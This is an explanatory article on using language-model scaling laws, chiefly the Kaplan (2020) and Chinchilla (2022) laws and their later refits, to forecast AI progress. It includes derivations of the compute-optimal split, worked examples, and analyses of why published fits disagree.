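# Updating forecasts of AI progress when a new scaling law is published

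## What a scaling law says and how forecasts use one

In machine learning, a scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to estimate the result of a training run far larger than any they have done. AI developers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to estimate how good future models will be, and when. The two most influential laws for language models are the one OpenAI published in 2020 and the one DeepMind published in 2022. They imply different ways to allocate a training budget, so forecasts based on the first needed revision when the second came out.

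### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss is its average error in predicting the next token of text held out from training, so lower is better. Loss is usually measured in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 14%. No model can reach a loss of zero, because ordinary text is not perfectly predictable.

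The laws relate loss to a few quantities. Model size (N) is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Training tokens (D) is the number of word pieces the model processes during training. Training compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training. For a standard dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token, C is about 6 × N × D. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. A compute budget therefore fixes the product of N and D, but not the ratio between them. The compute-optimal allocation is the combination of N and D with the lowest predicted loss for that budget, and it is usually summarised by the tokens-per-parameter ratio, D divided by N.

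Most scaling laws are power laws, in which every doubling of a resource multiplies the error by the same factor. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size when data is plentiful, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. If a model with 1 billion parameters had a loss of 3.00, the first doubling would add 1 billion parameters and lower the loss by 0.15, to 2.85. The tenth doubling would add 512 billion and lower the loss by only about 0.10. Halving the original loss would require a model about 9,000 times larger.

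### The Kaplan law

Kaplan's team at OpenAI trained transformers, the standard language-model architecture, with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed smooth power laws in model size, data and compute, some over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network (deep and narrow, or shallow and wide) hardly affected the loss.

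"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also found that large models learn more from each token than small ones do. It concluded that the efficient way to use a fixed amount of compute is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off. In its fits, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 5.4 times larger but train on only about 1.9 times the data.

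"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives a formula for loss that has no floor, and says the formula must eventually fail. Under the paper's allocation of compute, data grows so slowly that the predicted loss eventually drops below the loss that so little data could support. The two trends cross at around 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token, though the parameter and token counts could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction.

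Developers followed the broad advice. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* traces large models such as GPT-3 to it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists the largest dense models of the time, most of which were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. The last row below shows the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained in response.

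| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. Picking the lowest-loss run at each level of compute gave exponents of 0.50 for model size and 0.50 for data. Fixing nine compute budgets, varying the model size within each and finding the bottom of the resulting valley gave 0.49 and 0.51. Fitting one formula to all the final losses gave 0.46 and 0.54. On any of these, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. (The disagreement with Kaplan has a lot to do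 with learning-rate schedules and with how small the earlier models were.)

The formula is the part that forecasters mostly use:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, what would remain with unlimited model size and data. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite data, and only these shrink as power laws. Putting in the numbers for Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, gives a size penalty of 0.052 and a data penalty of 0.251, for a total loss of about 1.99. For a model a quarter of the size with 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalties come to 0.083 and 0.163, and the total to about 1.94. Gopher was short of data far more than it was short of parameters.

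The team checked this twice. At 10^21 FLOP, the Kaplan law put the best model at 4.68 billion parameters, and DeepMind's analysis put it at 2.86 billion. They trained one of about each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model ended with the lower loss. Then they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on what they describe as Gopher's compute budget. (The 6ND rule gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher.)

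Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. It scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1% against 54.4% on the BIG-bench collection of tasks. This comparison is a little less clean as a test of the law than the small one, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, and there were only two runs at that scale. But the two comparisons agree, and a better optimiser seems unlikely to explain why Chinchilla did better than a 280-billion-parameter model four times its size.

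The MMLU result also beat a forecast. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the second figure more than a year early. Compute allocation cannot explain the whole miss, since Gopher had already passed the first figure. But Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher with roughly the same compute, and a forecaster who watched only the growth of compute would have had no reason to expect that gain.

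### From compute to a date

A forecast that rests on a scaling law goes through five steps.

1. **Compute.** Estimate how much training compute developers will have in each future year, from trends in spending and hardware.
2. **Allocation.** Split that compute between model size and data.
3. **Loss.** Put the resulting N and D into the law and read off a predicted loss.
4. **Capability.** Judge what a model with that loss will be able to do.
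5. **Date.** Find the year in which the predicted capability first reaches the level of interest.

A forecast uses the law in steps 2 and 3. The law doesn't predict how many chips a company will buy, and linking a loss to a skill takes separate evidence. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's internal test text, and adds that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. (These figures are on a different scale from the DeepMind ones, because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer.) Some forecasts skip the middle steps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, combines benchmark results into a capabilities index, on which the leading models gained about 0.6 units a year, and extends that trend as a naive forecast. A new scaling law doesn't change such a forecast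 unless the forecaster has some reason to think that the law will alter the trend.

Forecasts that do use the law often use its published coefficients directly. In *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) list work that used DeepMind's fitted values, including an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers, a well-known argument that developers would run out of text, and a calculation of how far to shrink a model to save on serving costs. They refitted the law, got different coefficients, and warned that many of these results might need revising.

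A law can also influence a forecast less visibly, through the choice of what to measure. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, points to an earlier projection that simply extended the historical growth in parameter counts and cited the Kaplan law as a reason for tracking parameters. Under the Chinchilla law, that is a poor choice because a smaller model can perform better than a larger one, as Chinchilla did compared with Gopher.

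### Three kinds of new law

What a forecaster has to redo depends on which part of the calculation the new law changes.

Some laws change the best allocation. Chinchilla replacing Kaplan is the main case, but there are smaller ones. A 2023 law for training repeatedly on the same text favoured smaller models and more passes through the data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training (2026)* reports that refitting the underlying Chinchilla-type formula reverses this advice, favouring larger models. After such a change, the forecaster has to redo step 2 and every later step, even if the compute projection still holds.

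Other laws change the predicted loss at a given allocation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the Chinchilla formula is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data, because the formula treats the penalties for limited size and limited data as independent. They raise the sum of the penalties to a fitted power, which lets size and data interact, and cut the typical prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. A forecaster could keep every planned N and D and still get different losses in step 3. In practice the categories overlap, because fitting the new formula also changes A, B, α and β, which changes the best split between N and D.

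The last kind adds a resource that the old law left out. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws cover pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that more pretraining compute still helps, but that improvements increasingly come from later techniques, such as letting a model use more compute while it answers. Laws for these other resources now exist. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to include the compute used to sample many answers to each question. When the budget covers both training and sampling, the best choice becomes a small model trained on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio implies, because a small model takes little compute to run many times.

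For reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens out at a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues against this curve because most training runs never get near the ceiling, and also considers a simpler law in which the score rises with the logarithm of compute. Both curves fit well, and their extrapolations are highly reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics, but less steady in coding and planning. That is a short extrapolation for a forecaster, since Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated from a largest fixed budget of 3 × 10^21 FLOP to Gopher's budget, which was nearly 200 times as large.

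A scaling law for a new resource may also measure success differently. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) notes that many studies of repeated sampling count a question as solved if any one of, for example, 100 answers is correct. A user gets a single answer, so they benefit only if the system can pick out the correct one. A forecaster therefore has to check which score the law predicts before using it in step 4.

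### Conditioning a forecast on a law

Conditioning a forecast means revising it to account for a specific piece of new evidence. Here the evidence is a published scaling law, which affects the forecast in two ways that are easy to confuse.

A new scaling law is evidence about how training works. The best way to split compute between model size and training data was the same in 2020 as in 2022, when it was published. Forecasters learned in 2022 that Gopher's compute could have trained a better model, and that the models of the day were a worse guide to what their compute could do than they had seemed. How much a forecaster should update depends on how much they trust the new fit and how much of it they already expected.

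Publishing a scaling law also changes how developers split compute between model size and training data. Nardo's projection accounts for this by keeping compute growth unchanged and switching to the Chinchilla-optimal split from April 2022. Predicted parameter counts drop at once and then grow more slowly, while predicted dataset sizes jump. This assumes that developers follow the new law, and Nardo's own data give some reason for caution. The 45 language models in the sample, published between 2018 and 2022, fell somewhere between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws, although the Kaplan law was widely accepted for much of that time. A forecaster might reasonably expect developers to move towards a new optimum without reaching it.

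Nardo points out that developers who believe a mistaken scaling law avoid the runs that would expose it. Under the Kaplan law, developers had little reason to go much beyond 300 billion tokens, so for two years hardly anyone did, and hardly anyone saw how much more data would have helped. The many successful models trained according to that law are therefore weaker evidence for it than they seem. Runs that departed from the recommended split, like the pair at 10^21 FLOP, deserve more weight.

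## Working out the best split between model size and data

If a new paper gives a full Chinchilla-style formula, a forecaster can find the compute-optimal split between model size and data with a few lines of calculus. If it gives only curves, the forecaster can still read the split off them, but less precisely.

### Deriving the optimum

Start from the formula and the compute constraint:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with C = 6ND

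Once C is fixed, choosing N also settles D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves one unknown:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(C/6)^(−β)·N^β

As N grows, the size penalty (the second term) falls. The data penalty (the third term) rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(C/6)^(−β)·N^(β−1) = 0

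Multiplying through by N and putting D back in gives the condition for the optimum:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N, and then using D = C/(6N), gives

N* = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)).

Hoffmann and colleagues print these formulas without the intermediate steps. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, go through the steps for models trained on text descriptions of molecules, and also derive the tokens-per-parameter ratio. In the notation used here it is

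D*/N* = (1/G²)·(C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

The condition in the middle of the derivation means that, at the optimum, raising N by 1% lowers the loss by as much as raising D by 1%. The first gain is about 1% of α times the size penalty, and the second is about 1% of β times the data penalty. If the gains were unequal, moving some compute between model size and data would lower the loss. With Gopher's penalties of 0.052 for size and 0.251 for data, 1% more parameters would have lowered the loss by about 0.0002 nats and 1% more tokens by about 0.0007, roughly four times as much.

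N* grows as compute to the power β/(α+β), so a smaller α means that model size should grow faster. When α is small, the penalty for limited model size shrinks slowly as the model grows, so model size has to increase a lot for that penalty to fall in step with the penalty for limited data. Xu and colleagues found an extreme case, with α = 0.017 and β = 0.430 for the most common way of writing molecules as text. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 9 times as large and trains on only 9% more tokens.

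For ordinary text, α and β are much closer together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that when they are nearly equal, the exponent on C in the ratio is close to zero, so the best ratio hardly depends on compute. This is why people can quote "20 tokens per parameter" without giving a budget, but that rule of thumb would not hold under a new law with unequal exponents.

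### How fast the loss falls along the optimum

Putting N* and D* back into the formula shows that both penalties fall at the same rate as compute grows. The reducible loss (everything above E) is therefore proportional to

C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent αβ/(α+β) is about 0.154 with the published Chinchilla coefficients and about 0.178 with the 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, who re-estimated the coefficients from data points read off a plot in DeepMind's paper. With ten times the compute, the reducible loss falls by 30% under the published coefficients and by 34% under the refit.

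This exponent is smaller than either α or β because extra compute has to be split between more parameters and more tokens. Halving an excess loss that falls with exponent α takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). Under the refit, halving both penalties takes 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens, and so 49 times the compute. Under the published coefficients, it takes 91 times the compute. The two fits describe largely the same training runs, yet they differ by almost a factor of two on this compute multiplier, which matters a lot to a forecast.

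These exponents aren't directly comparable with the one in the Kaplan law, where loss falls as C^(−0.050). The Kaplan exponent applies to the whole loss, since that formula has no floor, whereas the Chinchilla exponents apply only to the part of the loss above the floor, E.

### One budget under three laws

For a budget of 10^26 FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's, C/6 is 1.67 × 10^25. The published coefficients give G = 1.34 and an exponent of 0.4516 for N, so N* = 3.3 × 10^11 and D* = (C/6)/N* = 5.0 × 10^13. The refitted coefficients (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658) give G = 0.12 and an exponent of 0.5126.

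The Kaplan law needs a different calculation. Kaplan and colleagues give the best model size directly, as 1.3 × 10^9 × C^0.73, with C in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the budget is about 1.16 million of them. (Putting in FLOP by mistake would give an absurd answer.)

| Law | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
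| Kaplan, 2020 | 35 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.014 | 1.32 |
| Chinchilla, published coefficients, 2022 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 153 | 1.80 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 16 | 1.88 |

The Kaplan row is the roughest. Its token count comes from C = 6ND, but Kaplan and colleagues' separate formula for data gives 0.9 trillion. The two differ because their C is the minimum compute, which a developer would approach only by training with very small batches. A run at the batch size they consider practical takes twice as much compute. If the developer spends 10^26 FLOP at that batch size, the best model has about 21 trillion parameters and 0.8 trillion tokens. Nardo's version of the Kaplan optimum, a straight line in the logarithm of N × D, gives about 22 trillion parameters and 0.7 trillion tokens.

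None of these variants rescues the loss figure. The budget is more than 100 times the point at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their own trends to contradict each other, and the contradiction is easy to see here. Their compute law predicts a loss of 1.32, while their data law implies that half a trillion tokens can't get a model below about 1.57. (Neither number is comparable with the Chinchilla losses, which come from different text and a different tokenizer.)

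The difference between the two Chinchilla rows is more surprising, and part of it comes from rounding. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise values of 0.2849 for β and 0.3392 for α in comments in the paper's source file. Because the formula raises numbers like 10^25 to a power, the extra digits move the optimum at 10^26 FLOP from 330 billion parameters to 424 billion, and from 50 trillion tokens to 39 trillion.

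A forecaster can catch this kind of problem by first reproducing a figure the paper reports. Hoffmann and colleagues say their fitted formula puts the best model size for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 billion parameters. The printed coefficients give 32 billion, and the unrounded ones give 40 billion. Checking the compute figures in a paper's tables against 6ND also helps. One row in their appendix lists 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens, but the figure should be 1.26 × 10^25.

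Rounding doesn't explain the rest of the gap. The other two methods in DeepMind's paper don't use the formula, and interpolating in their tables gives 800 to 900 billion parameters and 19 to 21 trillion tokens at 10^26 FLOP. These estimates are close to the refit's and far from those given by the published coefficients. Someone who relied on the published formula in 2022 would have expected a run of this size to need about three times as much text as the refit implies.

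The coefficients also have to come from the same fit. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit raised E by 0.12 and made the penalties shrink faster, and these changes partly offset each other. Combining E from one fit with the penalties from the other would give a loss that matches neither fit.

### When a paper gives only IsoFLOP profiles

Many papers publish IsoFLOP profiles instead of a full formula. Each profile is a curve of final loss against model size for runs that used the same compute. The curve is U-shaped because models to the left of the minimum are too small and models to the right have seen too little data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that have used this method.

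1. For each compute budget, train models of several sizes, with D = C/(6N).
2. Fit a parabola to loss against log N for each budget, and take its lowest point as N*.
3. Plot log N* against log C and fit a straight line. Its slope is the exponent a in N* ∝ C^a, and the exponent for data is b = 1 − a.

A reader of the paper usually starts from the third step. For example, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its allocation only this way. Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, and fitted the best number of tokens, which the paper confusingly calls N*, as 0.29 × C^0.53. Meta extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and reported an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens.

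Putting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP into the printed formula gives 10.5 trillion tokens, not the 16.55 trillion that Meta's paper states. This is the rounding problem again, since the paper elsewhere gives the exponent as 0.537, according to Czech and colleagues. It is safer to start from an optimum that the paper states and use the exponent only to extrapolate from there. Going from 3.8 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP multiplies compute by 2.63, and 2.63^0.537 is 1.68, so the best dataset is about 28 trillion tokens. Dividing C/6 by that gives about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.53 would give almost the same dataset, 27.6 trillion tokens, because the extrapolation is short.

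Working out the best split requires a starting point as well as an exponent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that generate text by gradually filling in or cleaning up a whole passage. It found exponents similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best allocation used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla law implies, with a correspondingly smaller model.

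The slope can differ too. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which covers a recurrent alternative to the transformer, a is 0.575 and b is 0.424. The best ratio falls by about 30% with every tenfold increase in compute, so a single ratio would be misleading for such a model.

It also helps to check which parameters a paper counts. Some papers leave out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors and make up a large share of a small model but very little of a large one. This understates the size of small models the most, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which studies networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, reports its exponent under three ways of counting. With embeddings left out, as in the Kaplan law, a is 0.748, and the best ratio falls from 25 tokens per parameter at the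 smallest budget to under 5 at the largest.

IsoFLOP profiles give the allocation, but a forecast also needs a loss. If the paper shows the lowest loss on each profile, the forecaster can fit E + k·C^(−γ) to those values. Since γ = αβ/(α+β) and a = β/(α+β), the exponents are α = γ/a and β = γ/b. With only a few compute budgets, E is hard to estimate precisely, and errors in E cause errors in both exponents.

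Another way is to refit the formula using a published result as a constraint. For C4, a public dataset of web text, DeepMind had reported only that model size and data should grow equally, which implies α = β. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) combined this constraint with DeepMind's data points for C4 to fit a complete formula. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gives 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

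Fitting a parabola introduces some error. The true loss curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the bottom of the parabola sits slightly to one side of the real minimum. Czech and colleagues applied the three steps to noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla formula. They recovered the exponent exactly, but their predicted token counts at 10^24 FLOP were 0.3% to 5% too low, with larger errors when the model sizes on each curve were more widely spread. The problem is worse when the sampled sizes drift away from the true optimum as the budget grows, because this distorts the exponent as well. On data points taken from Meta's plot, the parabola method predicted about 60% more tokens at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP than fitting the full formula did.

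### How flat the optimum is

An error of 60% is serious for a forecast of dataset sizes but hardly matters for a forecast of loss, because loss changes very little near the best model size. The table below shows what the refitted law predicts at 10^26 FLOP when a developer picks the wrong model size and uses all the remaining compute on data.

| Model size relative to the best | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss (nats) |
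|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 254 billion | 66 trillion | 258 | 1.8877 |
| Half | 508 billion | 33 trillion | 65 | 1.8818 |
| Best | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 16 | 1.8799 |
| Double | 2.03 trillion | 8.2 trillion | 4 | 1.8818 |
| Four times | 4.06 trillion | 4.1 trillion | 1 | 1.8878 |

Doubling the model changes the ratio by a factor of four and raises the loss by 0.002 nats, or 0.1%. This follows from the condition for the optimum. Near that point, the gain from one resource almost exactly cancels the loss from the other, and only a second-order effect remains. If a model is k times the best size, the loss rises by approximately

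½ · αβ · (ln k)² × (reducible loss at the optimum)

For k = 2 under the refit, that is about 3% of a reducible loss of 0.063.

The same calculation shows how much the choice of law affects loss. If the refit is right, a developer who follows the published Chinchilla coefficients would train 330 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. That ratio of tokens to parameters is more than nine times too high, but the loss would be only 0.005 nats above the minimum. Following the Kaplan law would raise loss by about 0.058 nats, almost doubling the reducible loss. This is probably an underestimate, because the Kaplan split has only 0.014 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to leave out five runs with fewer than 0.4 because their losses were much higher than the formula could fit. Loss therefore changes little near the best split but rises substantially further away, and the move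 from Kaplan to Chinchilla mattered far more for loss than the later correction to Chinchilla did.

The flatness of the loss curve near its minimum also helps explain why published ratios disagree so much. At 10^20 FLOP, closer to the scale at which researchers fit these laws, the refit implies that doubling the model from its optimal size raises the loss by about 0.023 nats. Kaplan and colleagues attributed differences of around 0.05 nats between runs of a small model to noise. Fitting many runs together averages out some of this noise, but the best split remains much less certain than the loss it achieves. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above. By their central estimate, every split in that range comes within about 0.002 nats of the best loss at 10^26 FLOP.

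For the same reason, a large run that reaches its predicted loss is only weak evidence that its split was right. The spiking-network study trained one model at ten times the largest compute budget used in its fit and measured a loss of 2.76, against a prediction of 2.74. This supports the loss curve, but a model half or twice the size might well have come about as close.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that its IsoFLOP curves flatten as compute grows, and gives this as the reason for not worrying about the exact size of its 405-billion-parameter model. The formula predicts this flattening when loss is measured in nats, because the reducible loss shrinks. But missing the best model size by a given factor raises the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, and wastes the same share of compute. Under the refit, a model twice or half the best size reaches a loss that a well-allocated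 run could have reached with about 16% less compute. At four times or a quarter of the best size, nearly half the compute is wasted.

Other estimates are of the same order. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Czech and colleagues estimated that the 60% error in Meta's token count wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. A developer has good reason to care about an error of that size. A forecaster who is uncertain about next year's compute by a factor of two can mostly ignore it when predicting loss, but not when predicting a model's parameter count or how much text it will need.

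## How much weight to give the new law

A new scaling law usually gives a different best split from an older one. It is safer to give each law a weight and use both in the forecast than to switch to the new one outright, because a published law is only an estimate from a few dozen or a few hundred training runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) points out that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions, including the best tokens-per-parameter ratio. The history of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws gives some idea of how large the resulting errors can be.

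### The replication of the Chinchilla fit

Besiroglu and colleagues took the data for their 2024 refit from a scatter plot that showed each run's model size and compute by position and its loss by colour. The colour scale had 256 shades, so they could read the loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of DeepMind's more than 400 runs and fitted the formula to 240 of them.

| Coefficient | DeepMind's fit (unrounded) | 2024 refit | Standard error of refit |
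|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a, the exponent in N* ∝ C^a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The differences in E and β are far too large to be due to chance. DeepMind's fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

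DeepMind had also reported a narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated their own uncertainty by bootstrapping: they drew 240 runs at random, with replacement, from their 240, refitted the formula, and repeated this 4,000 times. Their 80% interval for a was about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide as DeepMind's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 600,000 runs.

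One of DeepMind's lead authors later explained that the team had mistakenly averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which caused the fitting program to stop too early. The same thing happened in every bootstrap refit, so the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values and the refits were nearly identical.

A very narrow interval can be a reason to trust a law less. If a paper gives no interval, a forecaster could roughly estimate one by adjusting the replication's standard error for the paper's number of runs. With 60 runs instead of 240, the standard error of a would be about 0.036, assuming similar noise and a similar range of runs.

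*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports the refit's central estimate. Its fit to 73 ordinary training runs also gives a = 0.513, with a 90% interval that rounds to 0.513 at both ends. Even if that interval correctly reflects the noise among those runs, it leaves out any error they all share, for example from the choice of data or the way of counting parameters.

### Why the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws disagreed

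Kaplan and colleagues put *a* at 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.50, a gap that noise can't explain. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused it. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's team had not matched the gradual lowering to the length of each run.

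*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found a simpler explanation. Kaplan's team left embedding parameters out of both model size and compute, and many of their models were very small. In DeepMind's models, the number of embedding parameters is roughly 47,000 times the cube root of the number of other parameters. By that formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has about 4.7 million embedding parameters, more than 80% of the total. With 1 billion other parameters, embedding parameters make up less than 5% of the total.

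Pearce and Song then used the refitted Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering Kaplan's range of sizes, and analysed them without the embeddings. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's coefficients. So even if the Chinchilla law were exactly true, measuring it Kaplan's way would give something close to the Kaplan law. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

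In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to move from one law to the other, one change at a time. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's team had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size (the number of tokens processed in each training step). The table shows the exponent they measured after each change, on two sets of web text.

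| Training setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| No decay, but tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team left out the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction. This omission understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in Porian's set and about 90% for the smallest. The learning-rate warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models needed extra data to get past it. The batch size was also fixed, at about half a million tokens, so the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

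Matching the decay to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, made little difference. The warmup was the part of the schedule that caused trouble. The last row of the table uses a constant learning rate and still agrees closely with the Chinchilla law, so decay isn't needed to get the Chinchilla exponent, although it does lower the loss. Pearce and Song's small runs also suggest that decay has little effect on the exponent, since switching to DeepMind's kind of schedule raised theirs only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49.

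Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have biased their results towards the Chinchilla ratio. They think the effect is small, and their tuned settings gave similar results on OpenWebText2, where they had done no tuning.

The two explanations differ in how much of the error they attribute to counting, partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73 rather than 0.88 and did not look at the warmup. But in both, the errors are largest for small models and shrink as models grow. Such errors tilt the fitted line, so they distort forecasts most when a forecaster extrapolates.

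The effect of a parameter-counting error depends on its form. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that DeepMind's reported parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives, but that refitting with either set hardly changes the results. In tests with deliberately distorted counts, multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio of training tokens to parameters but not its trend with compute. Adding the same number to every count, which is closer to what happens with embeddings, gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with compute.

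*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* shows the same problem within a single set of runs. Its exponent is 0.75 under Kaplan's way of counting parameters, 0.62 with the output layer included and 0.56 with every parameter counted. All three lines fit about equally well (R² is about 0.996), so a reader can't detect the problem from the quality of the fit. The exponent also depends heavily on the number of compute budgets used. With all parameters counted, it is 0.45 from two budgets, 0.54 from three and 0.56 from all four.

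### When a new formula changes the optimum

Two researchers can also fit different formulas to the same runs and get different advice. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, splits the training data into batch size in tokens (M) and number of training steps (K), so that D = M × K. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the Chinchilla formula, the law is

L = E + A/N^α + P/M^p + Q/K^q

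If a developer always picks the best batch size, the three-term law reduces to a formula of the Chinchilla type, with a data exponent of pq/(p+q). Its compute-optimal split differs from that of a Chinchilla formula fitted directly to the best runs, though the two ought to match. The direct fit has α = 0.166 and β = 0.336, so the best model size grows as C^0.67. The three-term law has α = 0.132 and a data exponent of 0.079, so the best model size grows as C^0.37. With ten times the compute, the best model is 4.7 times larger under the direct fit and 2.4 times larger under the three-term law.

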